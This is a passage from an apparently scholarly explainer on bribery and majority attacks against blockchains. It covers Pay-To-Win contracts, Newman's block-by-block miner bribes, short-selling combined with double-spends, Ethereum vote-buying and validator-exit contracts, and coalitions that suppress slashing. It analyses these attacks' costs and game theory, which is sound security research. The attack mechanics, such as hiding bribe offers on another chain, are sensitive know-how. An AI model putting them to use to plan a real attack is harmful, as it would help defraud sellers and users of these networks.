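(6 × 8.25) + (7 × 1) + 0.5 = 57 bitcoins,

and most of this is compensation for the six replaced blocks. The fixed reward has since halved, so with the same fees and bonus the cost would now be about 38 bitcoins. If the attack fails and none of the seven blocks survive, the attacker loses 58.25 bitcoins, which is hardly more than the cost of succeeding.

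A failed attack costs the attacker more when some miners refuse the bribe, because the attacker has to fund a longer race. Judmayer and colleagues budget for 21 blocks if 67% of the hash power accepts. By their formulas, the attacker then has to lock up about 244 bitcoins and could lose about 174.

#### Why the guarantee makes the attack cheaper

Promising to pay miners in every case saves money because the attacker no longer has to pay a large risk premium. In the whale attack, a miner who doubts that the fork will win multiplies the payment by a small probability, which is why the 10% miner wanted 141 times the normal reward. In Pay-To-Win, the same miner gets at least the normal reward whichever fork wins, so a small bonus is enough.

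The attacker takes over the risk that the fork loses, but this risk is much smaller for the attacker than for a miner. A miner who decides alone assumes that the fork will have 30% of the hash power. If the guarantee attracts a majority, the fork will almost certainly win as long as the money lasts. Much as in the P + epsilon attack, the guarantee makes the loss it covers unlikely.

Judmayer and colleagues compared the cost of their Pay-To-Win attack with Liao and Katz's simulations and concluded that it was 87% to 96% cheaper, or roughly ten times cheaper. But they read Liao and Katz's figures as bitcoins, and the figures are in block rewards, each worth 12.5 bitcoins at the time. The table converts them to bitcoins. Both attacks start six blocks behind.

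| Share of hash power on the fork | Whale attack, block rewards | Whale attack, bitcoins | Pay-To-Win, bitcoins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67.0% | 1,000 | 12,500 | 108.5 |
| 76.4% | 768 | 9,600 | 101.5 |
| 88.7% | 1,205 | 15,100 | 96.5 |
| 99.9% | 2,599 | 32,500 | 95.5 |

In this comparison, Pay-To-Win costs about a hundredth as much as the whale attack, or less. As more miners join, Pay-To-Win gets slightly cheaper because the race is shorter, while the whale attack gets more expensive once the attacker has to win over small miners.

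But the whale figures assume that miners ignore what others might do, and Ebrahimpour and Sayad Haghighi's schedule shows that much of the cost depends on this assumption. Their attack cost 105 bitcoins on average at a block reward of 6.25, though it failed more often than not. At the same reward, Judmayer and colleagues estimate that a successful Pay-To-Win attack costs 58 to 71 bitcoins if at least two thirds of the hash power accepts. The guarantee's main advantage over a carefully planned bribe on the fork is therefore a better chance of success.

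Judmayer and colleagues implemented the contract and a program that lets miners use it, and tested both on a private copy of Ethereum. A complete attack cost about $355 in fees, when the fixed reward for one Bitcoin block was worth about $120,000. They used a formula to calculate the chances of winning the race. Their model assumes that every miner hears about the offer at once, exchange rates stay constant, and miners care only about short-term profit.

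### Who hears about the offer

The attacker wants to tell every miner about the bribe without alerting the victim. A seller who finds out in time can offer miners a bribe to stay on the main chain, up to the value of the payment at stake, and the attack becomes an auction. Paying the bribe on another chain helps the attacker hide it, because a seller who watches only Bitcoin sees a competing fork but not the offer behind it. To find the offer, the seller would have to monitor every chain that could host such a contract. Judmayer and colleagues add that attackers could use privacy tools on the funding chain to hide who receives the money.

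A public contract also lets strangers share the cost of a fork. Several attackers who each want to reverse a payment in the same period could fund one together, so even payments much smaller than 57 bitcoins might be worth reversing.

The method does not work against every coin. Litecoin uses a different hash function, Scrypt, which was too expensive for an Ethereum contract to check when Judmayer and colleagues wrote. They warn that this is weak protection, because Litecoin's developers can't control what other blockchains will be able to compute.

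Soóki-Tóth and Seres (2025), who study contracts aimed at Ethereum's validators, think that relying on a second chain makes these attacks considerably less practical. Validators sign their votes, and a contract can easily check a signature. The contract can therefore pay the bribe in the same step in which it receives the proof, so neither side has to go first.

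## Would miners refuse because an attack harms what they own?

Even if a contract guarantees the bribe, bitcoins could become worthless after the attack. Miners often keep some of the coins they earn, and their machines are useful for little besides mining. If an attack scares buyers away, both the coins and the machines lose value. *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* (Budish, 2018) notes that the Bitcoin Wiki lists the majority attack under "Probably Not a Problem" for this reason.

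Bitcoin miners use ASICs, chips that can only compute Bitcoin's hash function. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) values all of these machines at roughly $20 billion. *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020) argues that an attacker could not recover much of what it spent on them, and that the price of bitcoin would collapse too quickly for even a successful attack to be profitable. *Optical Proof of Work* (2019) applies the same reasoning to payments from outside, arguing that owners have a reason not to rent machines to an attacker because the machines would probably lose value.

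### How much do the machines add to security?

Budish, an economist, first asks how secure Bitcoin would be if the machines kept their value. The journal version, *Trust at Scale* (2025), appeared in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. The argument has three steps:

1. Anyone can start mining, so miners keep joining until mining only just covers its costs. If *N* is the amount of hash power, *c* the cost of running one unit of it for the length of one block, and *p* the pay per block, then *N*·*c* = *p*.
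2. An attacker who brings *A* times as much hash power as everyone else, for *t* blocks, spends *A*·*N*·*c*·*t*. This has to be more than *V*, the gain from a successful attack.
3. Together, these give *p* > *V* / (*A*·*t*).

Suppose sellers wait an hour and the attacker spreads the payments over another hour. The cheapest attack then uses about 1.43 times the honest hash power and lasts 14 blocks, so *A*·*t* is about 20. Each block must therefore pay miners at least 5% of what an attack could gain. Budish puts miners' actual pay at about $250,000 per block, which protects against a gain of about $5 million. Protection against a single $1 billion attack would take $50 million per block, or $2.6 trillion a year, because users have to pay for security in every block.

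These are gross costs. A winning attacker also collects the rewards for the new blocks, which cover the whole cost if the attacker mines as efficiently as everyone else, the difficulty stays the same and the coin's price doesn't fall.

If the attack makes the machines worthless, the attacker loses the machines' full value instead of a few hours' running costs. Budish assumes that machines account for 40% of mining costs and that interest and depreciation on them come to 50% a year. Under those assumptions, pay of $250,000 per block supports machines worth $12.5 billion, 2,500 times the $5 million above.

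Mining machines can lose all their value before the coin's price falls to zero. Of every $100 that miners earn, $60 goes on electricity and other running costs and $40 pays for the machines. If the price falls by 20% for good, miners earn $80 and have $20 left for the machines, which lose half their value. A permanent 40% fall makes them worthless.

Budish thinks this may explain why nobody has attacked Bitcoin, but also lists cases in which the machines deter nobody:

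- **General-purpose chips mine well enough.** The attacker can put them to other uses afterwards. In 2018, Bitcoin's specialised chips were at least 1,000 times more efficient, so this didn't apply to Bitcoin.
- **Old machines are plentiful.** A new generation of chips can make older ones too power-hungry to earn a profit. They are then almost free, and an attacker who needs them for a few hours pays little more than the electricity bill. A fall in the price of bitcoin for some unrelated reason could have the same effect.
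- **The attack doesn't lower the price.** Miners then go back to work with machines that are worth as much as before.

### The price of compensating every miner

Budish's attacker supplies the machines. Newman (2023), in *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks*, uses the same reasoning to price an attacker who bribes the miners. Let *R* be the block reward, *T* the length of the attack in blocks and *v* the number of future blocks whose rewards the miners would lose if the coin collapsed. Compensating every miner in full costs

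(*T* + *v*) · *R*.

Newman attributes this bound to Budish. If *v* is 200,000 blocks, or just under four years, the bribe is more than 1.2 million bitcoins at the block reward of the time, over 5% of all bitcoins in existence.

Newman objects that the attacker doesn't have to pay this much, because a miner who refuses the bribe still loses everything if the attack succeeds without them. The bribe only has to cover the extra risk that the miner creates by joining.

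### One miner in a hundred

Suppose 100 equal miners each own machines worth $200 million, and the machines become worthless if at least 51 of the miners join an attack. The attacker replaces the ordinary pay that joining miners give up during the attack. A miner's choice changes the result only if exactly 50 of the other 99 join, so the expected loss from joining is $200 million times the chance of that.

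| What a miner expects of the other 99 | Chance that the miner's choice decides | Expected loss from joining | Total for 100 miners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50 will join | 100% | $200 million | $20 billion |
| Each tosses a fair coin | 8% | $16 million | $1.6 billion |
| Any number from 0 to 99 is equally likely to join | 1% | $2 million | $200 million |
| Each joins with a probability of 70% | 0.002% | $4,300 | $430,000 |

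The first row shows full compensation. The third uses Newman's rule of thumb that a miner's chance of deciding the result is roughly its share of the hash power. In that row, a miner who joins the attack causes expected damage of $200 million (1% of $20 billion) but bears only $2 million of it, and the other 99 miners bear the rest.

By the same rule, the total bribe shrinks as mining is split among more miners. If ten miners owned the $20 billion of machines, each would want $200 million, or $2 billion in all. A thousand miners would want $20,000 each, or $20 million in all. If miners are convinced that the attack will succeed whatever they do, the attacker doesn't have to compensate them for their machines.

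However, the attacker doesn't know which row the miners believe. A bribe of $5,000 is enough in the last row but far too small in the others. As with the guided bribes that Karakostas and colleagues studied, there is also a split equilibrium, in which exactly 50 miners take the bribe and the other 50 refuse. Here, that equilibrium holds for any bribe below $200 million.

### Newman's block-by-block bribe

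Newman removes the split equilibria by changing the bribe as the race goes on. The attacker's fork starts some blocks behind and has *T* blocks to catch up. Some miners always defend the main chain, either because they are honest or because they are too large for the bribe to tempt them. The attacker pays whoever finds a block on the fork the ordinary reward plus a bonus that depends on how close the race is.

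The bonus covers what the largest miner the attacker wants to recruit expects to lose by mining one block on the fork. Suppose that miner has 5% of the hash power and would lose $1 billion if the attack succeeded. If mining the next block on the fork instead of the main chain raises the attack's chance of success by two percentage points, the bonus is $20 million. If it raises the chance by one in a million, the bonus is $1,000.

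Newman's proof works backwards from the last block. If that block decides the race, the attacker offers its finder slightly more than the largest recruit's entire future income, so any recruit accepts. Miners at the previous block can predict this, so they only need compensation for the effect of their own block. Repeating this step back to the start gives a unique subgame perfect equilibrium, in which all the recruits mine on the fork at every block.

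Newman worked out the cost for Bitcoin, at a block reward of 6.25 bitcoins and a price of about $25,000:

| | Cautious case | Favourable case |
|---|---|---|
| Largest miner the attacker recruits | 5% | 3% |
| Hash power that always defends | 40% | 20% |
| Time limit | 2,500 blocks | 400 blocks |
| Average cost | 12,200 bitcoins ($310 million) | 1,293 bitcoins ($33 million) |
| Highest possible cost | 2.35 million bitcoins ($60 billion) | 820,000 bitcoins ($21 billion) |

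Both attacks undo about a day of transactions and almost never fail. Full compensation would cost about a million bitcoins, and the average cost in the cautious case is a little over 1% of that. The highest possible cost in this case, though, is more than double full compensation. This happens if the race stays close for a long time, because every block then matters and every bonus is large.

That outcome is extremely unlikely, and Newman suggests that the attacker might insure against it. But every recruit is guaranteed to join only if the attacker can pay even then. Miners who suspect that the money will run out have a reason to return to the main chain when the race gets close, which is when the attacker needs them most. Newman answers that an attacker with enough at stake would always prefer to keep paying. To rely on this, miners would have to know how much the attacker stands to gain,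 and an escrow large enough to convince them instead would hold about an eighth of all bitcoins.

The cautious attack also takes about five days on average, and the public can see it happening. Newman assumes that a failed attack leaves the price unchanged, but an attack this long and visible could lower it even if it fails. Miners would then be easier to bribe, because refusing would not recover what they had already lost.

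### Large owners and large pools

Large owners are harder to bribe in Newman's model. If four miners each own a quarter of the machines, an attack needs three of them. A miner who expects the other three to toss coins has a 37.5% chance of deciding the result and $5 billion at stake, so would want a bribe of about $1.9 billion. The total for all four is $7.5 billion, compared with $1.6 billion for the 100 small miners. The attacker has only four people to persuade, but four owners can also agree to refuse more easily than 100 can.

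In Liao and Katz's whale attack, concentrated mining made bribery cheaper, but the miners in that attack lose if the fork fails. Newman's miners lose if the fork wins, and a small miner can accept a smaller bribe than a large one because its joining barely raises the chance that the fork wins. The whale attacker pays only if the fork succeeds, while Newman's attacker pays for every block.

Pools complicate this, because the people who direct the hash power don't own most of it. Marginal Revolution's *Bitcoin is Less Secure than Most People Think* (2019) pointed out that four pools had nearly half of Bitcoin's hash power, and that an attack would only require them to agree on slightly different blocks. The post mentions the value of mining equipment as a reason for pools to refuse, but much of that equipment belongs to their members.

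Suppose a pool has 20% of the hash power and its operator keeps 1% of its earnings. On Newman's estimate of just over three years of future blocks, and at today's reward of 3.125 bitcoins per block, a collapse would cost the pool about 99,000 bitcoins. The operator would lose less than 1,000 of that. Three such operators would control 60% of the hash power, and an attacker could fully compensate all three for about 3,000 bitcoins.

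This makes bribing operators look much cheaper than bribing owners, but the figure leaves out what else an operator could lose. Members can move to another pool once they notice the attack. Newman doubts that they would, since F2Pool kept most of its members after it manipulated its block timestamps for profit. The law may be a stronger deterrent. Newman expects that organising such an attack in the United States would count as market manipulation, and a large pool's operator is easier to find than an anonymous miner.

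### Can an attack pay for itself?

Nakamoto argued that a miner with a majority of the mining power would earn more by following the rules. *"Zero Cost" Majority Attacks on Permissionless Blockchains* (Gans and Halaburda, 2023) shows that such a miner can earn more by attacking, even without double-spending, because the attack brings in extra transaction fees.

Suppose an attacker has 60% of the hash power and a block holds 2,000 transactions. Users send 15,000 transactions an hour, of which 7,200 pay a fee of $5 and the rest pay $1. The attacker starts a private fork and ignores everyone else's blocks.

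| | Attacker follows the rules | Attacker mines the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks per hour on the winning chain | 6 | 3.6 |
| Blocks per hour that the attacker finds | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Average fees per block | $6,800 | $10,000 |
| Attacker's fees per hour | $24,480 | $36,000 |

The attacker does the same work and finds the same number of blocks, but the other miners' blocks disappear from the winning chain along with their rewards. That chain has less room for transactions, and the attacker fills all of it with those that pay the highest fees, including ones that other miners would have confirmed. If the attack lasts until Bitcoin next adjusts its difficulty, the attacker also starts to find blocks faster and earns more fixed rewards.

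The attacker doesn't need to own a majority of the hash power. A miner with 10% could rent another 50% by paying its owners slightly more than they would earn by following the rules. In this model, the higher fees would cover this premium and leave the attacker a profit.

The result has limits. Someone who brings in all their hash power from outside still makes a loss, because a fork that grows as fast as the old chain has no shortage of block space. The slower public chain also raises the fees that the remaining miners earn, which may attract new ones. If the newcomers are efficient enough and arrive quickly, the attacker needs more hash power and the profit disappears.

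Gans and Halaburda's calculation omits changes in the coin's price, which could easily matter more than the fees. Budish puts miners' total income at about $36 million a day, so an attacker who went from earning 60% of it to all of it would gain about $14 million a day. If this attacker owned 60% of the $20 billion of mining machines, a permanent 1% fall in the price would reduce their value by about $300 million under Budish's cost assumptions, which equals three weeks of the extra income. If the attacker rented most of the machines, their owners would bear most of this loss.

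Gans and Halaburda think these attacks could escape notice because an attacker with nothing to double-spend can carry them out in short bursts. They also expect the attacks to drive out small miners, who repeatedly lose their blocks, and so to concentrate mining further. They call the evidence mixed on whether a fall in the coin's price deters attackers.

### When the attacker wants the price to fall

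An attacker who bribes miners doesn't have to own any machines, so the fall in their value costs the attacker nothing. The attacker can even profit from it, as Ford and Böhme pointed out, by short-selling the coin. This puts the usual defence in a difficult position. If an attack barely moves the price, miners have little to lose by joining. If it makes the price collapse, they have a lot to lose, but outsiders have a reason to pay for the collapse. (In proof of stake, the locked coins take the place of the machines.)

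Newman combines short-selling with a double-spend. Suppose the price is $25,000:

1. The attacker buys 20,000 bitcoins for $500 million.
2. The attacker borrows another 20,000 and sells them for $500 million.
3. The attacker sells the first 20,000 for $500 million as well, and then bribes miners to undo that sale.
4. The attacker has the first 20,000 bitcoins back and uses them to repay the loan.

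The attacker is left with $500 million, or about $190 million after the average bribe in Newman's cautious case. The profit doesn't depend on how far the price falls, because the attacker repays the loan in bitcoins. If the attack fails, the attacker still owes 20,000 bitcoins and has to buy them at the market price, which may have fallen anyway.

Markets for such bets have grown quickly. In March 2018, outstanding Bitcoin futures on the two main American exchanges were worth about $160 million. By April 2024, those on the major crypto exchanges were worth about $24 billion, by Budish's count. Newman puts daily trading at well above 200,000 bitcoins, so the 20,000 in this example would be less than a tenth of that.

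Some attackers might not need to make a profit. *An Examination of Bitcoin's Structural Shortcomings as Money* (2025) reports an estimate by Harvey that the machines for a one-week majority attack would cost about $4.6 billion, which a determined state could afford. Based on Newman's averages, bribing the miners would cost that state less than a tenth as much.

Secrecy is a harder problem for an attacker who does want a profit. The offer has to reach miners with more than half of the hash power, and any of them can short-sell the coin too, which would protect them against the loss on their machines and make them more willing to join. But if they start selling before the attacker has finished, the price falls early and the attacker loses much of the profit.

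## Do forfeitable deposits in proof of stake solve the problem?

A fall in the coin's price hurts every miner, including those who refused the bribe. Proof of stake allows a more targeted penalty, slashing, which takes deposits only from validators who provably broke the rules and can do so even if their attack failed.

Slashing also makes it costly to look for accomplices. Without it, a validator who hoped to double-spend could sign two conflicting blocks and lose nothing if too few others did the same for the attack to work. With slashing, anyone can submit the two signatures as evidence, so the validator risks the whole deposit before knowing whether others will join. A briber then has to offer more than the deposit, even when making a P + epsilon offer.

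### How large must the bribe be?

Karakostas and colleagues add a fourth term, E[*G*·*X*], to their formula for what a participant stands to gain. *G* is the deposit the validator gets back at the end, which is zero if the validator signed two conflicting blocks. *X* is the price, which drops if the attack succeeds and otherwise stays the same. A block needs signatures from validators with two thirds of the total power, so two conflicting blocks can both get enough signatures only if validators with at least a third of the power sign both.

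Suppose 100 validators each have 1% of the power, so an attack needs 34 of them. Each has deposited 1,000 coins worth $10 apiece, and a successful attack would lower the price to $1. The attacker offers every validator a guided bribe of $5,000. The table shows the total a validator ends up with from the deposit and the bribe.

| | You refuse | You take the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| The other 99 refuse | $10,000 | $5,000 |
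| The other 99 take it | $1,000 | $5,000 |

If the other validators refuse the bribe, each validator does best by refusing too, so honesty is a Nash equilibrium. Without the deposit, even a tiny guided bribe would have broken this equilibrium. By Theorem 8, honesty is an equilibrium exactly when no validator's bribe exceeds the value of their deposit before the attack, which is $10,000 here.

Everyone taking the bribe is also an equilibrium. If the other 99 take part, one validator can't stop the attack, and refusing only saves a deposit that is now worth $1,000. By Theorem 9, this equilibrium holds if every bribe is larger than the deposit's value *after* the attack. A more damaging attack is therefore cheaper to sustain. If the price fell only to $9, the attacker would have to pay each validator more than $9,000. If it fell to zero, any bribe would be enough and slashing would have no effect.

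The attack requires only 34 of the 100 validators. If 35 take part, none of them can stop it alone, and a bribe of slightly more than $1,000 each is enough. The bribes total about $35,000, while the 100 deposits were worth $1 million before the attack.

The validators as a group do badly in such an outcome, even counting the bribes. Karakostas and colleagues calculate that with guided bribes, no deposits and a 90% fall in price, the validators' best possible total payoff is at least 2.5 times their total in the worst equilibrium. But no validator can do better by refusing alone.

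The attacker's other option is to pay some validators more than their deposits. Theorem 10 covers an attacker whose budget is at most a third of all deposits, or $333,333 in the example, which is enough to do this for 33 validators. There is then an equilibrium in which those 33 take the bribe and lose their deposits, everyone else refuses, and the attack fails.

Karakostas and colleagues worked out this limit for several real systems at the prices of January 2024:

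| System | Deposits | A third of the deposits |
|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | $64.6 billion | $21.5 billion |
| Solana | $34.8 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Polygon | $2.7 billion | $890 million |
| Cosmos | $2.4 billion | $793 million |
| Tezos | $648 million | $216 million |
| Polkadot | $90 million | $30 million |

These sums are far larger than the tens of bitcoins that Judmayer and colleagues' attack on Bitcoin would cost. But they are the price of moving validators away from an honest equilibrium. Keeping validators in a dishonest equilibrium can cost much less, and the theorems don't determine which equilibrium validators will expect.

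Dilution, which withholds newly issued coins from offenders, gives the same results as a deposit if the withheld coins are worth as much. Validators don't have to lock up their money, but issuing the new coins lowers the value of the coins that ordinary users hold. If validators earned 4% a year on their stake, withholding a year's coins would deter an offender about as much as a deposit of 4% of the stake.

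Karakostas and colleagues test these penalties only against guided bribes, because honesty is already an equilibrium when the attacker pays only if the attack succeeds. They also assume that the offence leaves proof and is always punished. These assumptions fail when validators sell behaviour that breaks no provable rule, or when they break the rule but prevent the protocol from punishing them.

### Buying votes on Ethereum

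Ethereum's validators each deposit at least 32 ether. But a validator who votes for an older block instead of the newest one hasn't signed anything contradictory, and nobody can prove that the newer block reached them in time. The main contract in *Bribers, Bribers on The Chain, Is Resisting All in Vain?* pays for this kind of vote.

Suppose block 100 is the newest, an honest validator is due to propose the next block, and the briber is due to propose the two after that. Ethereum publishes this schedule at least 6.4 minutes ahead, so the briber has time to prepare.

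1. The honest validator publishes block 101. The briber pays willing voters to vote for block 100, as if block 101 had never arrived.
2. In the next 12-second slot, the briber publishes a rival block 101, also attached to block 100, and pays willing voters to support it. Honest voters keep voting for the original.
3. In the slot after that, the briber publishes block 102 on top of the rival. Ethereum gives a timely new block a temporary bonus worth 40% of one slot's votes. If the briber's branch is now heavier, honest validators follow the rules and switch to it.

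Let α be the briber's share of the stake and β the fraction of the remaining stake whose owners would take the bribe. The attack works if

2(1 − α)(1 − β) ≤ 0.4 + α + (1 − α)β.

The left side is two slots' worth of honest votes for the original block. The right side is the bonus plus one slot's worth of votes for the rival. The votes for block 100 in step 1 help neither branch, since both contain that block, but they keep the willing voters from supporting the original.

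With 10% of the stake, the briber needs 1.8(1 − β) ≤ 0.5 + 0.9β, so β must be at least 48%. The willing voters then hold at least 43% of all stake, which brings the total behind the attack to at least 53%. This minimum total doesn't depend on the briber's own stake. If *x* is the combined share of the briber and the willing voters, the condition becomes 2(1 − *x*) ≤ 0.4 + *x*, or *x* ≥ 53.3%. A briber without a majority can therefore carry out the attack, but only by bribing enough validators to reach a majority for two slots.

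The bribes cost very little, because each one only has to replace the reward for a vote and the deposit is never at risk. With network data from April 2025, they came to less than 0.09 ether, or about $334 at the July 2025 price, for every combination of α and β at which the attack works. That amount covers voters in one slot. The briber pays voters in two, but twice the amount would still be under $700, while the paper puts the total value of validators' deposits at about $115 billion. A proposer can typically earn more than the bribes cost by choosing and ordering the transactions in a single block.

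Posting an offer in the contract cost $2.18 in fees in July 2025, and claiming a bribe cost $1.52. An Ethereum upgrade in May 2025 helped keep these costs low by having everyone who votes for the same block sign an identical message, so a contract can combine thousands of signatures and check them at once.

The damage is limited, however, because the attack replaces only one recent block and works only until Ethereum finalises that block. To replace a finalised block, validators with at least a third of the stake would have to sign conflicting votes and risk their deposits. A seller who waits for finality is therefore safe from this contract. Single-slot finality, a proposed upgrade that would finalise blocks almost as soon as they appear, would extend that protection to everyone. Raising voting rewards would also make votes more expensive to buy, but the network would have to issue more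 coins to pay for the higher rewards.

The attack also needs validators with 43% of the stake to accept an offer that stays open for seconds. Soóki-Tóth and colleagues expect validators to run software that watches for such offers and accepts any profitable one, as many traders already do with other opportunities on Ethereum.

### Paying validators to leave

A briber can also gain power by shrinking the rest of the network, using a contract that pays validators who prove that they were active and have since signed a request to leave. These validators get their deposits back because leaving breaks no rule. Such a contract would be impossible under proof of work, because no blockchain can check that a miner has switched off a machine for good.

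The bribe has to match what a validator would have earned by staying. Each departure raises the rewards of those who remain, so the last validator to leave requires the largest bribe. Lido, the largest staking operator, held about 23.9% of the stake in September 2025. To reach 33%, where it could threaten to stop Ethereum from finalising blocks, Lido would need about 318,000 other validators to leave. The equilibrium bribe is 9.23 ether per validator, worth about $41,000 at the time.

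Soóki-Tóth and colleagues call the bribe per validator accessible for a motivated attacker, but the total is about 2.9 million ether, or $13 billion. The extra staking rewards would not cover that, so the attack makes financial sense only if the briber also earns more than 250,000 ether a year from an outside source, such as luring the freed coins into the briber's own financial application.

The 9.23 ether figure also depends on how far ahead validators look. It includes about nine years of future rewards, discounted by 8% a year. That is half the value of staying forever, so a validator who counted all future rewards would want about twice as much. The calculation also leaves out what departing validators could earn elsewhere with their 32 ether, which would lower the price. A validator could exploit the contract by leaving, collecting the bribe and coming back under a new address. Paying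 the bribe in instalments for as long as the coins stay out would prevent this, but that extension doesn't exist yet.

A third contract sells influence over the random number that decides who proposes future blocks. Each proposer in a group of 32 slots contributes to this number. Whoever holds the last two slots can publish or withhold each of their two contributions, and so choose among four results. The contract lets other validators bid for the result they prefer. A proposer who withholds a block loses the reward for that block but keeps the deposit.

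### When the attackers control the punishment

Validators who sign two conflicting blocks leave proof, but they may still keep their deposits. Chung and Liu-Zhang (2026) explain in *Too Late to Slash* that the protocol takes a deposit only after someone submits the two signatures in a transaction and that transaction is in a finalised block. But validators decide what goes into blocks, and there may be enough offenders to keep the transaction out.

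Chung and Liu-Zhang define the monopoly threshold as the smallest share of voting power with which a coalition can always both finalise any two conflicting blocks and decide which transactions enter the chain. If a block needs signatures from two thirds of the power, a coalition with two thirds can do both without anyone's help. That share is twice the minimum needed for a safety violation.

The remaining problem is to find out whether enough validators are willing, without anyone signing conflicting blocks too early. A contract on the attacked chain solves it:

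1. Before a deadline, willing validators sign a statement that they want to take part. The statement is not a vote for a block, so it isn't evidence of double-signing.
2. After the deadline, the contract looks up how much power the signers have. If they are below the threshold, it calls the attack off, and nobody has done anything punishable.
3. If they have reached the threshold, the contract gives the signal. Every member computes the same pair of conflicting blocks and signs both.
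4. The members keep every transaction that would slash one of them out of the chain. They let their own withdrawal requests in, on both branches.
5. They keep this up until the withdrawals take effect and their deposits are out of reach.

The contract involves no payments and only reveals members' existing willingness to attack. In the model, each member gains a fixed amount ε if the attack succeeds, for example from a double-spend, and loses their whole deposit if the protocol slashes them or their withdrawal fails.

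Theorem 3.3 states that it is a Nash equilibrium for every rational validator to follow these steps, no matter which of the others are honest. If the rational validators together fall short of the threshold, the contract cancels the attack and they earn nothing, and no single validator could change that by deviating. If they reach the threshold, each earns ε, and no deviation earns more. By Corollary 3.5, staying honest while the other rational validators follow the steps earns zero, so joining is strictly better. These conditions don't depend on the size of the deposit, so a gain of $1,000 would be enough to attract validators with $1 million each at stake.

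This last claim is sensitive to any doubt about the plan. Chung and Liu-Zhang also consider a small probability η that something goes wrong, for example that a withdrawal arrives too late. Joining then pays only if

ε > (ε + deposit) × η.

A validator who stood to gain $1,000 and lose a $1 million deposit would refuse to join if they thought the plan had more than a 0.1% chance of failing. Larger deposits therefore still deter validators who aren't sure the coalition will succeed.

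As with Zhang and colleagues' contract, universal honesty remains an equilibrium because signing up alone earns nothing, but an outsider could change that by paying people to sign up.

#### Rewards for informers and secret membership

Some protocols could pay part of a confiscated deposit to whoever reports the offence, which would tempt members to report one another. Chung and Liu-Zhang respond by having each member put collateral into the contract. If the protocol slashes any member, the contract destroys all the collateral. Each member's collateral must be at least the sum of the rewards available for reporting everyone else.

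This amount can be large. With 100 validators and a reward of 1 ether for each report, every member would have to put up 99 ether, about three times Ethereum's minimum deposit. Members would get it back after a successful attack but would have to raise it first. Large rewards for informers can therefore make a coalition harder to form, even though they do not eliminate the equilibrium.

A stricter protocol could punish validators simply for enrolling, but members could enrol through new user accounts that nobody can connect to their validators. Punishing a validator for an account of unknown ownership could punish an honest one, so a protocol that never punishes honest validators cannot punish this kind of enrolment. A deposit of at least 2ε per account deters anyone from enrolling several times to make the coalition look larger than it is, because each validator can recover only one deposit.

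#### What the result leaves standing

Chung and Liu-Zhang describe their construction as idealised, not as a deployable attack. In Karakostas and colleagues' model, validators lose their deposits whenever there is proof against them, while in Chung and Liu-Zhang's they keep them whenever the coalition is large enough, so the two sets of theorems apply to different coalitions. Attackers with between one third and two thirds of the power may be able to finalise conflicting blocks but can't be sure of suppressing the evidence. Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden's positive result for deposits also holds only up to two thirds.

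The model leaves out any fall in the coin's price. Members withdraw their deposits in full, but the attack may have made the coin less valuable. If the price fell by 10%, a member with a $1 million deposit would lose $100,000. As with Newman's miners, though, this loss affects a member's decision only to the extent that joining makes the attack more likely.

The result also covers only penalties that the protocol carries out automatically, not those that a court or the chain's community might impose. Chung and Liu-Zhang add that slashing is still useful against carelessness. Validators commonly lose deposits by accident, for instance by running the same key on two machines.

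### Shutting out the other validators

A coalition of validators can profit by ignoring everyone else, without signing anything contradictory. *Rational Censorship Attack* (Yeo and Zhang, 2025) describes a contract through which validators agree to disregard messages and blocks from outside their group and keep all the rewards. Their incentive is the excluded validators' share of the rewards, so no outsider pays a bribe.

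Suppose ten validators have 10% of the power each, and the chain can run with 60%. The contract closes when six have joined. The six then ignore the other four, and each member's share of the rewards rises from 10% to 16.7%. Validators join in a random order that nobody knows in advance, so anyone who delays joining may end up among the four.

Yeo and Zhang prove that launching such an attack, joining it and truthfully declaring one's voting power form a subgame perfect equilibrium. Members have no reason to exaggerate their power, because the chain pays them according to their actual power, and a false declaration could start the attack before the group was strong enough. Slashing doesn't help, because a validator who ignores a message leaves no proof of misbehaviour, which Karakostas and colleagues concede their penalties need.

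The proof assumes that no validator is large enough to block the attack alone. It also assumes a known number of exclusions beyond which the victims would notice and the coin's price would collapse, so the coalition stops short of that number. In the example, the six would be safe if the market reacted only to five or more exclusions.

*A contribution to the critique of blockchain censorship* (Jiang, Yeo and Wen, 2026) examines how this affects large validators. If the coalition must admit nearly everyone to avoid notice, it can exclude only a few validators, and it gains little if they are small. But a large validator who arrives too late loses a lot.

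In a hypothetical example, four large validators hold 15% of the stake each, 96 small ones share the remaining 40%, and the coalition closes once 90 validators have joined in random order.

| Large validators who get in | Probability | Their combined share of rewards |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 65% | 62.6% |
| Three | 30% | 55.4% |
| Two or fewer | 5% | 45% or less |

On average, the four large validators together earn 59.5% of the rewards, less than the 60% they would earn if everyone followed the rules. The small validators hold only 40% of the power and can't run the chain alone, so the attack fails if the large validators refuse to take part. In simulations with real stake distributions from Ethereum and Solana, Jiang and colleagues also found cases in which large validators lose.

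However, this compares the attack with no attack. If the other 99 validators in the example join, a large validator who refuses gets nothing, because the coalition reaches 90 without them. So each large validator still prefers to join if they expect the rest to. The four would have to refuse together, which is easier for a few large operators than for hundreds of small ones.

### Making silence expensive to buy

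Many smart contracts depend on someone raising an alarm, for example when a price feed stops or a computation produces a false result. An attacker can profit by paying everyone who might raise it to keep quiet. *Resilient Alerting Protocols for Blockchains* (Mouallem, Breidenbach and colleagues, 2026) studies how much the attacker must pay. In its model, *n* nodes watch for trouble, and each has put down a deposit. If one of them submits a valid alert, every node that stayed silent pays a penalty λ. A single alert stops the attack, so the attacker has to silence all *n* nodes.

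Suppose there are 100 nodes, the penalty is $1,000, and the operator pays a total reward of $1,000 to those who raise the alarm. In the simplest design, the contract destroys the penalties. A node that raises the alarm gains at most the $1,000 reward and avoids a $1,000 penalty, so a bribe slightly above $2,000 is enough to keep it silent. Bribing all 100 nodes costs about $200,000, and the cost grows in proportion to the number of nodes.

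If the contract instead shares the penalties among the nodes that alerted, a lone alerter collects the penalties of all the others. In the example, that is $99,000, even without a reward from the operator. To make silence the better choice whatever the others do, the attacker has to offer each node at least that much, and the total is

λ*n*(*n* − 1) = $9.9 million.

The nodes' deposits need to be only $1,000 each, or $100,000 in all.

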